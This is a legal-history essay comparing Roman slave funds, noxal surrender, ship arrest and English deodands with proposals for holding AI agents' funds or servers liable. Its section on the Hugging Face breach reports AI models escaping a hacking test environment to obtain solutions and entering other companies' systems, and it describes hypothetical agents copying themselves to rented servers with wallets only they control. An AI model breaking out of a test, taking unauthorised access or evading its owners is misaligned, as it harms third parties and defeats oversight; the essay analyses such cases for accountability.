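# Making non-persons answer for harm: Roman slave funds, ship arrest, deodands and AI agents

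## What does it mean for something that is not a person to answer for harm?

Courts ordinarily look for a person or a company to pay for harm. Several legal systems have also attached the claim to a thing, or to a human being classed by law as a thing. People who had done business with a Roman slave could claim up to the value of a fund that the slave managed, and an owner whose slave had injured someone could hand the slave over instead of paying. Until 1846, owners in England forfeited a cart or an ox that had killed someone. Admiralty courts, which deal with shipping, still let the victim of a collision sue the ship.

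Lawyers and AI researchers have gone back to these old devices because AI agents, systems built on an AI model that plan and take actions for someone, have begun to do damage that nobody ordered. Some writers would attach a fund to each agent, and others would let courts seize the agent as they seize a ship. Such schemes might get victims money that they could not otherwise collect, but they might also let the companies behind the agents pay less. Judging which effect a scheme would have requires a few legal ideas that long predate software.

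### Persons, things and whose money it is

A legal person is anyone or anything that the law treats as able to hold rights, own property, owe duties and answer a lawsuit in its own name. A bus passenger and a bus company are both legal persons, so either can own a building, sign a lease and be sued. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes natural persons, such as human beings, whom the law recognises because of what they are, from corporate or "fictional" persons, which exist only because the law creates them. The paper classes rivers that have become legal persons as fictional persons. It argues that the person is really an organisation that acts for the river, since a parliament can abolish the organisation but not the river.

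The law treats anything that is not a person as an object, including dogs and, wherever it has ruled on the matter, AI systems. When an object causes harm, the law normally traces the harm back to a person, such as the manufacturer of a faulty product or the owner of an animal. If no such link exists, the event counts as an act of God. Alexander and colleagues expect this scheme to work less well as AI systems become more autonomous, because it is best suited to objects that people control and can predict.

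Liability is the legal duty to make good a loss or pay a debt. A driver who reverses into a parked car is liable for the repair. The parked car's owner can enforce that duty by an action in personam, a claim against a person, payable from everything that person owns. If the driver refuses to pay, the court can take money from his savings and part of his wages, even if they have no connection to the accident.

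An action in rem is a claim against a thing, payable from that thing or from security that somebody puts up to release it. In parts of the United States, for example, a local government can bring a case against a house after years of unpaid property tax and sell it, even if the owner has moved abroad and every letter to them comes back unopened. The ruling binds everyone with an interest in the house, including people who never came to court. But if the sale brings in less than the debt, the government can't recover the rest through this claim.

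Incorporating a company creates a similar boundary through legal paperwork. Under limited liability, the company's owners risk only what they put into it. A woman who buys £5,000 of shares in her cousin's restaurant company can lose the £5,000. If the restaurant poisons forty guests and cannot pay them all, the guests cannot claim the rest from her, provided she did nothing wrong herself.

Asset partitioning, the wider idea, means setting assets apart so that some creditors can reach them and others cannot. A landlord does this when he puts each of his ten buildings into its own company. A tenant who falls through a rotten staircase has a claim against one company, and the other nine buildings are normally out of reach unless the landlord is personally at fault. The partition also helps the tenant, because the other nine companies' creditors cannot take the building that stands behind her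 claim. Any partition, including a separate fund for an AI agent, can therefore both protect money for claimants and prevent them from reaching assets outside it.

A thing does not need rights or a mind to be made to answer for harm. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that courts came to arrest and sell ships because ships move about and can do immense damage while their owners are far away or hide behind shell companies. Courts could do this without believing that ships were conscious. Leibo and colleagues conclude that personhood is a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so an AI agent could be subject to sanctions without, for instance, getting a vote.

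Alexander and colleagues read less into the same kind of lawsuit. In their view, a case such as United States v. 422 Casks of Wine, from 1828, gave the court power over property whose owners might be absent or unknown, but gave the casks no legal standing. The two papers therefore disagree about whether to describe the ship or the cask as a sort of person. The disagreement matters for legal theory, but less to someone waiting for money, because the court can sell the thing on either description. Either way, the loss falls on the people who had a stake in the thing, usually the owner, and not on the thing itself. Making a thing pay can therefore still put pressure on a human being.

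### AI agents and the people behind them

By the end of 2026, an AI agent can use an email account and a means of payment, order goods, accept a seller's terms and start other agents to do parts of its job. In an interview for *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes a single task spreading across so many thousands of subagents that no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions.

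There is usually somebody at the top of that chain. The developer builds the model or the agent, the deployer puts the agent to work for its own purposes, and the user gives it a particular task. These roles belong to three different parties when a travel company rents a model from an AI laboratory and a customer asks the resulting agent to book a flight, but one company can fill all three. Lawyers call the person for whom someone else acts the principal. The word works well enough for AI, although an AI agent is not an "agent" in the older legal sense, which means a person.

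A principal may not have chosen the harmful act. In 2024, New York City launched a chatbot called MyCity to advise people on running a business. It told them they could take a cut of their workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. Nobody at City Hall had written those answers. Farrar reports that Weinstock and two Harvard colleagues treat this as one of the easier cases, because the public body behind the chatbot remains responsible for fixing its mistakes and compensating anyone they harm.

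### The Hugging Face breach

In a harder case, Hugging Face, a platform where much of the AI world shares models and datasets, announced on July 16, 2026 that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but could not tell them whose model was behind it.

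Five days later, OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, announced that its own models had got into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test of their hacking ability. It said they had escaped the test environment to obtain solutions to the test. OpenAI later said the models had also entered four accounts on four other services. The commentator Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, counts five customer datasets among the material the models reached. The public broadcaster KQED noted that OpenAI had instructed the models to hack, but not to hack another company.

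All the legal action that followed was aimed at OpenAI. In August, 15 states demanded an explanation (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). In September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, sued, arguing that OpenAI is responsible for what its agents do (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on November 16.

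### Two different gaps

People who look for new legal devices have one of two situations in mind, and they often fail to distinguish them. In the first, a principal exists but could not have foreseen or prevented what the agent did. Much of accident law depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care, so a careful principal may owe nothing and the victim may have to bear the loss.

OpenAI's opponents dispute that it was in that position. Bonta called the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and one of 80 known incidents (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He also considers it "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI described the incident as unprecedented. Its spokesman complained that the state had singled the company out over a challenge that every major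 AI laboratory has identified, and he pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards OpenAI has produced since the incident (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

That complaint may be fair as a point about even-handedness, but it is weak evidence that the break-in was a surprise. If every laboratory knows that models misbehave in this general way, a company that tests their hacking ability has some reason to expect trouble. For the test, OpenAI had also left off some of the protections it uses in its public products. Even so, a court may well find that OpenAI could not have foreseen this particular break-in.

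In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to describing AI agents as "rogue" or "autonomous". Investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour and neglect management's decisions risk making the company's defence for it. This worry is stronger for any legal device that formally names the agent as the wrongdoer. A 2025 California law already bars the crudest version of that defence, in which the defendant argues that the AI acted on its own.

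In the other situation, no principal can be found. For five days, Hugging Face had logs of thousands of actions but nobody to claim compensation from. A forthcoming article by Seán Boddy and others, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026), distinguishes two such cases. A principal may exist but be hidden or, more worryingly in their view, there may be no principal at all.

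Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its owner has died. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, imagines one that copies itself to a rented server and opens a wallet that only it controls. Lopez runs an advocacy group, the AI Rights Institute, and has a stake in the subject, but he concedes that nobody has yet documented such a system. Agents whose principals are hidden are a more ordinary problem than agents with no owner, and the same difficulty arises in tracing online fraud.

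The Hugging Face breach is weak evidence for the forecast that dangerous agents will operate with nobody answerable for them. As Lopez points out, the agents belonged to OpenAI, so California knew whom to sue. Farrar nonetheless presents the breach as one version of that future, and Boddy and his co-authors open with it.

If a company with money stands behind the agent, the victim may lack only a legal rule that makes the company pay, and a legislature can supply one without inventing a new kind of defendant. If nobody can be found, even the strictest rule has no one to apply to. A fund or a server within the court's reach can then help the victim a good deal, provided it exists and holds something of value.

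### Four questions to ask of any device

Four questions make it easier to keep track of the money in slave funds, ship arrests and digital wallets, which differ in many details.

1. Who or what does the claim name as answerable? In the suits over the Hugging Face breach it is OpenAI, and in the tax case it was the house. The name on the claim need not match the person who ends up poorer.

2. Which assets pay? A claim against OpenAI reaches whatever OpenAI owns. A claim against an agent's wallet reaches the wallet, which may be empty by the time anyone looks.

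3. Who receives the money? One might assume the victim, but the law group that sued OpenAI asked for an injunction, a court order to stop doing something, and an injunction pays nobody. California wants the company to change its practices and give up profits, and those profits need not go to Hugging Face.

4. What is left of the owner's own liability? Suppose an agent with a fund of $100,000 causes $10 million of damage. If the victims can empty the fund and then sue the deployer for the other $9.9 million, the fund has given them an extra source of payment. If the law treats the fund as the limit, they are $9.9 million short, and the deployer has bought its way out of a $10 million claim for $100,000.

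## How did Roman law protect people who dealt with slaves?

Slaves in ancient Rome kept shops, commanded ships, lent money and managed farms. If a merchant sold one of them oil on credit and was never paid, he could not sue the slave, who was not a legal person and owned nothing. Under Rome's old civil law he could not sue the owner either, because a contract bound only the two people who had made it. The owner still got the oil, since anything a slave acquired belonged to the owner at once.

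Heine and Quintavalla (2023), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, trace the problem to Rome's rise as a Mediterranean power, which brought in many slaves and led heads of families to give them more business to run. Outsiders were reluctant to deal with other people's slaves on these terms, so a rule that seemed to benefit owners probably reduced their trade.

The praetor, the magistrate in charge of lawsuits, gradually dealt with this by letting outsiders sue the owner. Praetors created six remedies for different situations, all concerning contracts. A merchant whom a slave had failed to pay could use them, but a passer-by whom the slave had run over with a cart had to claim under the separate rules on handing over the slave.

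*Gai Institvtiones or Institutes of Roman Law*, a textbook Gaius wrote in the second century AD, describes all six. Ulpian, Paul and other jurists argued over the hard cases, and their opinions survive in the Digest, a collection the emperor Justinian ordered in the sixth century. Scott (1932) translated it into English in *The Digest or Pandects*.

| Remedy | When a creditor could use it | What the owner owed |
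|---|---|---|
| Actio exercitoria | The slave was captain of a ship and made the contract for the ship | The whole debt |
| Actio institoria | The slave managed a business for the owner and made the contract for that business | The whole debt |
| Actio quod iussu | The owner authorised the deal, or approved it afterwards | The whole debt |
| Actio de peculio | The slave had a fund to manage | Up to the value of the fund, minus what the slave owed the owner |
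| Actio de in rem verso | The slave spent what he received for the owner's benefit | Up to the amount of the benefit |
| Actio tributoria | The slave traded with the fund and the owner knew | A fair division of the trading stock among all creditors, including the owner |

An owner's liability rose with his involvement in the slave's trading. If he knew nothing about it, he risked only the slave's fund and whatever he himself had gained, and he could first deduct what the slave owed him. If he knew and let it continue, he lost his priority over other creditors for the trading stock. If he put the slave in charge of a ship or a shop, or authorised the deal, he was liable for the full debt.

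### When the owner owed the whole debt

The rule for ships was the most favourable to creditors. When a captain needed a new sail in a foreign harbour, the seller often couldn't make enquiries about him first because, as Ulpian put it in Scott's translation, neither the place nor the time allowed it. The exercitor, who appointed the captain and collected the ship's earnings as its owner or hirer, was therefore liable for contracts the captain made for the ship. If a ship had several owners, the creditor could sue any one of them for the full sum and leave him to recover the others' shares.

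This liability was unlimited, but it covered only the job the captain had been given. A captain appointed to carry vegetables and hemp did not bind the operator by agreeing to carry marble. Lenders also had to take some care. A man who lent money for repairs did not have to make sure it was spent on them, but the ship had to need repairs when he lent it. The jurist Africanus had doubts about a lender who financed a sail on an island where nobody sold sails. If the captain borrowed honestly for the ship and only later decided to keep the money for himself, the operator bore the loss because he had chosen the captain.

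The actio institoria applied the same idea to shops, farms, moneylending and almost any other business. Ulpian thought it fair that someone who profits from a manager's contracts should also be liable for them. One of his examples is a baker who regularly sent a slave out to sell bread. If the baker let customers pay the slave in advance for a daily loaf, he was liable when the loaves stopped coming.

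An owner could avoid this liability by putting up a notice that forbade people to deal with the slave. The notice had to hang in front of the shop, in letters legible from the ground, and be written in Greek or Latin depending on the place. A customer who couldn't read had no excuse. But if rain destroyed the notice, the owner was liable again. He was liable even if the slave had taken it down to cheat a customer, unless the customer took part in the fraud.

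Paul reports a case that extended the idea of an appointment. Titianus Primus had put a slave in charge of lending money against pledges. The slave also took on the debts of barley dealers, and then he ran away. Primus argued that he had never appointed the slave for that business, and the jurists were inclined to agree. But the emperor upheld the judgment against Primus, because he seemed to have let the slave act for him in all these dealings. Zwalve (2002), in *Callistus' Case*, reads this as a decision about appearances, under which an owner who lets a slave carry on for long enough can't later deny the slave's authority.

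The third unlimited remedy, quod iussu, applied when the owner had authorised the transaction. He could do so in person, by letter or through a messenger, for a single loan or for everything the slave did. Ulpian's example of a general authorisation is "Transact what business you desire with my slave Stichus, at my risk." The owner could withdraw his permission until a debt arose. After that he owed the full amount because, as Gaius explained, the creditor had relied more on the owner's credit than on the slave's.

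### When the owner owed only part

Many slaves had no such appointment or permission but did have a fund called the peculium, which was whatever property the owner let the slave manage and account for separately. It could include cash, land, stock, money owed to the business and even other slaves, who might have smaller funds of their own. The fund legally belonged to the owner, who could add to it or take it back. *Incomplete Organizations* (Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire, 2014) describes owners who promised a slave his freedom if he increased the fund by a set amount, which gave the slave a reason to run the business well.

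The actio de peculio made the owner liable up to the value of this fund, even if he had forbidden people to deal with the slave. The notice outside the shop therefore protected him from unlimited liability but not from this claim. The creditor sued the owner, not the fund, which only set the maximum he could recover. Judges valued the fund at the time of judgment, so a creditor could win even if it had been empty when he sued. If the fund grew later, he could sue again for the rest of what he was owed.

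The actio de in rem verso covered benefits that the owner had received. Gaius imagines a slave who borrows 10,000 sesterces from Titius, uses 5,000 to pay one of his owner's creditors and spends the rest on something else. The owner owes Titius the first 5,000 whatever the state of the fund, but owes the rest only as far as the fund will cover it. Gaius treated the two limited claims as a single lawsuit in which the judge looked first for a benefit to the owner and then, if necessary, at the fund.

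The jurists counted repairs to the owner's house as a benefit, along with grain bought for his household, even if the grain later burned in his barn. They counted decorative stucco only if the owner had agreed to it, because he should not have to pay for luxuries he would never have ordered. If he had not agreed, Ulpian let the lender remove the stucco as long as this would not damage the house.

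The actio tributoria applied when the owner knew that the slave was trading with the fund and did not object. The owner then had to divide the trading stock among everyone with a claim on the business, himself included, in proportion to what each was owed. The praetor let him carry out the division, and a creditor who received too little could sue for the difference. Ulpian allowed separate divisions for separate shops, so that people who had supplied a shop on one side of the Tiber did not lose out to creditors of a shop on the other.

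### How much of the fund a creditor could reach

Under the action de peculio, the owner deducted whatever the slave owed him before anyone else was paid. Ulpian justified this with the fiction that the owner, because he was always present, had already sued his own slave and won. The owner could also deduct what the slave owed to other members of his household and any loss he had suffered from the slave's theft.

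The deduction gave owners a reason to exaggerate what their slaves owed them. The jurists limited this by requiring a real transaction, such as a loan, behind each debt; an entry in the owner's accounts was not enough. But an outsider still had to dispute accounts that the owner had kept. Gaius thought nobody would be foolish enough to take on the trouble of proving that a fund existed and was large enough if an unlimited remedy was available.

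Suppose the fund holds 10,000 sesterces, the slave owes his owner 4,000, and a trader claims 8,000. In an action de peculio, the owner first deducts his 4,000. The trader gets the remaining 6,000, which is 2,000 short of his claim, while the owner recovers his loan in full.

Under tributoria the trader and the owner rank equally. Their claims come to 12,000 and there is 10,000 to share, so each receives five-sixths of what he is due. The trader gets about 6,667 and the owner about 3,333. This assumes that the owner knew about the trading and that the whole fund is trading stock. If only 6,000 of it is stock and the rest is family silver, the trader's two-thirds share comes to 4,000, and he would do better under de peculio. With these debts, tributoria pays him more only if the stock is worth over 9,000. He could not bring both actions for the same debt. Gaius generally recommended de peculio,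 combined with the claim for any benefit to the owner, because a slave might have only a quarter of his fund in the business.

If the slave instead owes the owner 12,000, the deduction wipes out the fund and the trader gets nothing under de peculio. Under tributoria he would still get 4,000, as long as the whole fund was stock.

If the debts are the original ones and the slave spent 3,000 of the trader's money on mending the owner's roof, the owner owes that 3,000 because he benefited. The other 5,000 comes out of the 6,000 left in the fund after the deduction, so the trader recovers his full 8,000. Ulpian would reach the same result differently. In his view, money that a slave spends for his owner first reduces what the slave owes the owner. The slave's debt falls from 4,000 to 1,000, so the fund is worth 9,000 after the deduction, which is enough to pay the trader.

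The difference between the remedies becomes much larger if a second trader also claims 8,000. Under de peculio, whichever trader obtains a judgment first takes the 6,000 and the other gets nothing. Under tributoria, the claims total 20,000 and everyone receives half of their claim, so each trader gets 4,000.

The jurist Julian worked through a similar calculation. A slave's stock was worth 30 gold coins, his owner had lent him 15, and two outsiders had lent him 30 between them. The owner kept 15 and gave the outsiders the other 15. Julian said the owner should have kept only 10 and given each outsider 10, so they could make him pay another 5 in total.

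An owner could not defeat a lawsuit by emptying the fund when he heard of it, because the praetor counted back into the fund anything the owner had removed in bad faith. Ulpian applied this rule to an owner who transferred the fund to somebody else because he expected a claim, and to one who let the slave muddle the fund's affairs to the harm of creditors. An owner who had already taken out what the slave owed him could not deduct the same debt again in court. In the example, an owner who had taken out 4,000 could not deduct another 4,000 from the remaining 6,000.

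This protection depended on proving bad faith, so an honest withdrawal could leave creditors with nothing. Hansmann and colleagues describe the owner's maximum liability as the value of the fund plus any distributions or benefits he had received from it. The Digest passages in Scott give creditors less protection. Ulpian held that an owner who simply took back the fund, or accepted a gift from it, had not gained a "benefit" for the purposes of in rem verso. A creditor who arrived after such a withdrawal had to show that the owner had meant to cheat him.

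Creditors could also lose the claim by waiting too long. They could bring de peculio at any time while the slave remained in the owner's power. Once the slave died, or the owner freed or sold him, they normally had one year to sue that owner. Ulpian reasoned that the fund ended with the slave's death or sale, so a year's extension was enough. After a sale, creditors could also sue the buyer if the slave had a fund in his new household. They were worse off if the owner freed the slave, because he often took his fund with him, and Ulpian thought that creditors should not be able to bring de peculio against the freedman. The claim for a benefit to the owner had no such deadline, so it helped creditors who discovered the problem late.

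### Which remedies came first?

The order in which praetors introduced the six remedies bears on whether limited liability began as a favour to owners or to creditors. According to Heine and Quintavalla, most specialists think the limited remedies came last. These specialists rely on the order in Gaius's textbook or in the praetor's edict, as the Digest preserves it. The two orders differ on the remedy based on the owner's authorisation, which comes first in Gaius and last in the edict. On the majority's account, praetors first made owners fully liable, then capped their liability once they saw that unlimited liability was discouraging business.

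The historian de Ligt thinks instead that praetors introduced the limited remedies first, as a compromise. Owners had owed nothing under the old civil law, and he finds it implausible that praetors went straight from there to unlimited liability. In his view, they made owners liable in full only later, in cases where an owner had expressly authorised a slave with business experience. Heine and Quintavalla think there is too little evidence to settle the matter.

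Some creditors gained from de peculio under either chronology. The unlimited remedies never applied to an owner who had given the slave no post and no permission, so without de peculio the slave's creditors could not have reached the fund. Abatino, Dari-Mattiacci and Perotti make the related point in *Early elements of the corporate form* that Rome arrived at limited liability by extending the owner's liability to the assets that the slave managed. A modern company instead limits liability by reducing what its owners would otherwise owe.

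Owners could, however, arrange their business to take advantage of this ceiling on liability. Zwalve is convinced that rich Romans hardly ever went into trade without using slaves, and that they used slaves to avoid full liability. An owner could give the slave a fund instead of appointing a manager, stay in the background and risk much less. His creditors then had a smaller claim, but nobody has figures on how often this happened.

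### Was it a limited company?

Writers on AI have taken most interest in the peculium, partly because it looks so much like a company with limited liability. Callistus, the man in Zwalve's title, ran into that limit in AD 222. He had made a contract with a slave whose owner refused to pay more than the value of the fund, and he asked the emperor Alexander Severus whether he could recover the rest. The emperor confirmed the limit but reminded him that the owner would owe more if he had benefited from the contract, or if the slave had made it as his appointed manager.

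Zwalve concludes that slaves trading with a fund were the Roman equivalent of modern companies. He also argues that the law treated the fund, or peculium, as a fictitious person, citing the jurist Papirius Fronto, who compared a peculium to a man because it is born, grows, shrinks and dies. This simile is weak support for a claim about legal status. Ulpian, by contrast, warned that a slave cannot really owe or be owed anything, although people talk as if he could. Abatino and her co-authors are more cautious than Zwalve in the published version of *Depersonalization of Business in Ancient Rome* (2011). They call the slave-run business a "functional equivalent" of the modern corporation but accept that it was radically different in law.

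Hansmann and colleagues agree that the ceiling protected an owner who stayed out of the business in much the same way as limited liability protects a shareholder. But in their view, Roman law didn't protect the business's assets from the owner's personal creditors. If the owner of a slave-run pottery went bankrupt because of private gambling debts, the supplier who sold the slave his clay had no first claim on the pots, since they belonged to the owner just as his house did. When a shareholder in a modern company goes bankrupt, his creditors can take his shares but not the company's inventory.

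Hansmann and colleagues therefore classify the slave's business as a "non-entity", because they count a business as a separate legal entity only if its own creditors have first claim on its assets. Anyone who lent to a Roman slave had to consider the owner's other debts as well as the slave's business, whereas a lender to a company can concentrate on the company's books.

Another difference is that the Roman owner could deduct what he was owed before other creditors were paid, unless tributoria applied. A shareholder who lends money to his own company normally has no automatic right to be repaid first. Zwalve describes the owner as in effect a preferred creditor, and infers that there was usually very little left for anyone else. He bases this on the legal rules, not on records of actual bankruptcies, so "usually" may be too strong.

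The comparison also makes the Roman owner look safer than he was. A modern shareholder can vote to appoint a manager and approve a contract without becoming liable for the company's debts. A Roman owner who did either of those things could lose the limit on his liability. To keep that limit he had to leave the slave alone, which gave him a reason not to supervise the business, even if it might ruin its suppliers.

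The historical record suggests that these businesses stayed fairly small. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci, in *Agency Problems and Organizational Costs in Slave-run Businesses*, studied funds managed by slaves with several owners. They found mostly small and medium-sized businesses, and attribute this to problems of internal control and limited access to credit. Historians disagree about whether such joint ventures were common. Andreas Fleckner, in an abstract on Legal History Blog (*Fleckner on Peculium*, 2013), asks what role, if any, the peculium played in ancient society. In another abstract there (*Fleckner on Roman Business Associations*, 2014), he argues that no Roman form of joint business grew into a large firm with publicly traded shares, mainly because investors could not tie up their money for long.

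## Why were harmful slaves, animals and objects handed over or forfeited?

When a slave committed theft, violence or damage, Roman law let the owner choose between paying for the wrong and handing the slave over to the victim. This rule, called noxal surrender, was separate from the six remedies for contracts. A man whose barn a slave had burned down could not use those remedies to claim against the slave's fund, because he had made no contract.

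English law later took carts, horses and railway engines that had killed people, and American governments still take cars and boats because of crimes their owners did not commit. Under the Roman, English and American rules alike, an owner loses property because of harm connected with it. The Roman victim received the slave or the money, but the English Crown and American governments have mostly kept what they took.

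### Pay, or hand over the slave

Gaius explained the choice in the last part of his textbook, translated in The Latin Library's *Fourth Commentary*. He thought it unjust that a slave's misconduct should cost an owner more than the loss of the slave. The same rule applied to sons still under their father's authority. The claim for theft went back to the Twelve Tables, Rome's first written code. A later statute, the Lex Aquilia, covered damage to property, and the praetor added claims for insults and robbery.

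Suppose a slave worth 2,000 sesterces burns down a barn worth 5,000. If the owner hands him over, the owner loses 2,000 and the victim is still 3,000 short. If the slave is a trained accountant worth 8,000, the owner will do better to pay the 5,000 and keep him. The owner never loses more than the slave is worth. For a slave's debts, the limit on the owner's liability depended instead on the fund the slave managed, which might be worth far more than the slave himself. Surrender also left the slave in the hands of someone with a grievance against him. It compensated the victim only because he could sell the slave or put him to work, whereas a copy of an AI agent might be worth nothing to the person who received it.

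An owner lost the option of surrendering the slave if he had known about the wrong and could have stopped it. In Scott's translation of the Digest, Ulpian treats an owner who knowingly let his slave kill someone as if he had done the killing himself, and makes him pay in full. An owner who knew but could not intervene could still hand the slave over, as in Paul's example of an owner watching from the far bank of a river while his slave does damage against his wishes. If a slave had two owners and only one had known, the victim could claim the full amount from that one, while the other kept the right to surrender the slave. An owner who had known also stayed liable after he sold or freed the slave, and even after the slave died.

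Liability generally followed the slave, so the victim sued the buyer if the slave had been sold, or the slave himself if he had been freed. A buyer might therefore have to pay for a theft the slave had committed years before the sale, but the victim did not have to find out who had owned the slave at the time.

The victim needed an owner and a slave within reach. An owner owed nothing for a runaway unless he had arranged the escape. If he denied having the slave, the victim could make him swear to it or sue him without the option of surrendering the slave. If the slave died before the case had formally begun, the claim against an innocent owner ended. Julian held that an owner could escape a claim for theft by abandoning the slave, because nobody could sue over a slave who belonged to no one. The Roman remedy therefore failed when a slave had no owner, and writers on AI worry about the same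 problem with ownerless agents.

When one slave had harmed several people, only the first to win a judgment got him, and the courts would not enforce a later judgment against the old owner. If several slaves from one household stole together, the praetor limited the victim to what he could have claimed from a single free thief.

### The ox that butted and the horse that kicked

Owners of animals had the same choice between paying for the harm and surrendering the animal. Ulpian explained that an animal cannot commit a legal wrong because it lacks reason, so the rule did not depend on the animal being guilty. It covered animals that did damage out of their own bad temper. In a case put to the jurist Alfenus, a groom brought a horse to an inn, where it showed an interest in someone's mule. The mule kicked and broke the groom's leg. Alfenus said the groom could sue the mule's owner.

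If a person was to blame for the harm an animal did, the victim sued that person. A driver who overloaded a mule was liable if the load fell on someone, and a man who hurt a horse was liable if it then kicked someone. But a person who was kicked after merely patting a horse could claim from its owner. He could recover his medical costs and lost work but nothing for scars, since the jurists held that a free person's body could not be valued in money.

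Victims could not use this claim if an escaped bear harmed them. Ulpian reasoned that a person no longer owned a wild animal once it escaped, so there was no owner to pay or surrender it. Otherwise, as with slaves, liability passed to whoever owned the animal when the victim sued, and it ended if the animal died before the case began.

### How an English jury forfeited a thing

A deodand was an animal or object that its owner had to forfeit, or pay for, because it had caused a death. The word comes from the Latin for a gift to God. It first appears in an official text from 1275–76 on the duties of coroners, the local officials who looked into sudden deaths, but the practice is older.

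The coroner called a local jury to decide how the person had died. If the jurors thought an animal or a movable object had caused the death, they named it and valued it. The sheriff or another official then collected the thing or its value. Kirton-Darling's *Searching for pigeons in the belfry* notes that the sources disagree about whether the owner was entitled to pay instead of giving up the object. The proceeds went to the Crown, or to a landowner or town to which the Crown had granted the right.

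In medieval London, William Bonefaunt stood drunk and naked at the top of a stair to relieve himself, fell head first and died. The jury valued the stair at sixpence. When a drunken seaman, Elyas Ide, fell from a mast in 1336, the jurors named only a rope, worth ten shillings, because nothing else on the ship had been moving. William le Cupere climbed into a church belfry in 1272 to look for two pigeons and fell through an opening. His jury chose the ladder he had used to get in, although it had played no part in the fall. According to the record, a local prior had taken the ladder without permission. Kirton-Darling suspects that the jury somehow connected the prior with the death, though he may only have taken the ladder afterwards.

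Lawyers tried to work out rules from such decisions. Lord Campbell, a lawyer who led the campaign to abolish the deodand, described them to the House of Lords in February 1845, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. If a man fell while climbing the wheel of a stationary wagon, the owner forfeited the wheel. If the wagon was moving, he forfeited the wagon, the horses and the load. If a passenger fell asleep on top of a stagecoach and went under its wheels, the other passengers could lose their luggage. Anything fixed to land or a building, such as a door that fell on someone, was exempt. Ships were exempt in salt water but not in fresh water.

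The Lord Chancellor had found a case he thought even sillier. A man's cart overturns and throws him under a passing hay wagon. The Crown takes both vehicles, their horses and all the hay.

None of this depended on the owner's fault. If somebody took Campbell's sword without asking and killed a man with it, Campbell would lose the sword. Juries were less rigid than the rules suggest. Bonefaunt's stair, for example, sounds very much like part of a building. The historian Pervukhin, on whom Kirton-Darling relies, argues that juries largely created the law and legal writers tried to make sense of it later. Jurors seem to have considered carelessness as well as movement, and they could declare only a cheap part of an expensive object forfeit if they felt sorry for its owner.

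### What the family got

A dead man's family had no right to any of the money from a deodand. Campbell said that in Catholic England it had originally paid for masses for the soul of the victim, who had died without time to prepare. By the nineteenth century it was ordinary revenue.

The authorities sometimes gave the deodand to the victim's family as a favour. In 1825 they gave one London widow the £50 at which a jury had valued the coach and horses that ran over her husband, a hairdresser. They gave another widow the £10 set for a cask of ginger that her husband, a labourer, was carrying when he fell down a hole. The stuntman Robert Cocking died in 1837 because his parachute did not open, and the Treasury granted the parachute to a fund for his widow, who never collected it.

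A jury could also bargain by threatening a deodand. In 1833 jurors apparently used this threat to get a shipowner named Mellish to support John Skinner's widow. But a victim's family could not make the jury name an object or value it highly, or make the Crown give up the proceeds. Coroners' records usually omit where the money went, so nobody can say how often families received it.

### The railway awards

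In April 1833 a train of three sand wagons killed a girl called Jane Hazell, and the jury set the first recorded railway deodand, £2 on one wagon and its sand. By 1840, according to the *Monthly Law Magazine*, juries were setting sums of £500, £800 and £2,000. Kirton-Darling also mentions £1,400 against the Stockton & Darlington company.

On Christmas Eve 1841 a Great Western train ran into a landslide at Sonning, near Reading. The company had put third-class passengers in coaches between the engine and heavy goods, and the goods crushed the coaches. Nine people died. The jury attached "great blame" to the company and set a deodand of £1,000, although the coroner was reluctant. *The Times* then reported that friends of the dead would receive £100 each.

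Some of them wrote to Mr Palmer, the lord of the manor, to ask for the deodand. He replied in the newspaper that it might not belong to him and that it was too early to say how the money would be distributed. The historian Teresa Sutton found no sign in the company's accounts that it ever paid him, though it did pay hospital bills for the injured. The best-known railway deodand may therefore have produced nothing for the families of the dead.

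Companies challenged these awards in the Court of Queen's Bench, one of England's senior courts, which struck down one of £800 in 1842. Not every challenge succeeded, but Campbell told the Lords in 1845 that for ten years the court had almost always thrown out findings in which a jury used the deodand to punish negligence. He said that gross negligence that killed someone was manslaughter, and that the jury should have accused the negligent person. Jurors therefore could not record the company's negligence, their reason for making it pay, without giving the court a reason to cancel the award.

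Thomas Wakley, a member of Parliament and the coroner for Middlesex, described one such attempt in July 1846. A careless employee of the London and Birmingham Railway had caused a fatal accident. The company had kept him on after earlier serious offences, and the jury set a deodand of £2,000. Because Wakley expected trouble, he had his solicitors draft the findings and showed them to several eminent lawyers, including the Attorney General. One told him that the draft "would hold water". According to Hansard, Wakley said that the Court of Queen's Bench treated it as almost worse than waste paper.

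Revenue from deodands suggests how little the companies actually paid. According to Hansard, Lord Granville Somerset told the Commons that deodands brought £700 or £800 a year into the monarch's private funds. Landowners and towns received other deodands, so this was not the national total. Still, a single award of £2,000 would have exceeded two years of that income.

### Why did Parliament abolish the deodand in 1846?

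Parliament's second problem was that a man could sue a railway if its carelessness broke his leg, but his family could not sue if it killed him. The rule against such family claims went back to a case of 1808. Campbell gave the example of a husband who could not even recover his wife's funeral expenses after a coach accident. He later joked that a railway company would be extremely sorry to break the Lord Chancellor's leg but would not care at all if it killed him (Hansard, 7 May 1846). Lord Denman, the Lord Chief Justice, called deodands the only existing security against reckless killing, so he saw their abolition as a strong argument for giving families a claim.

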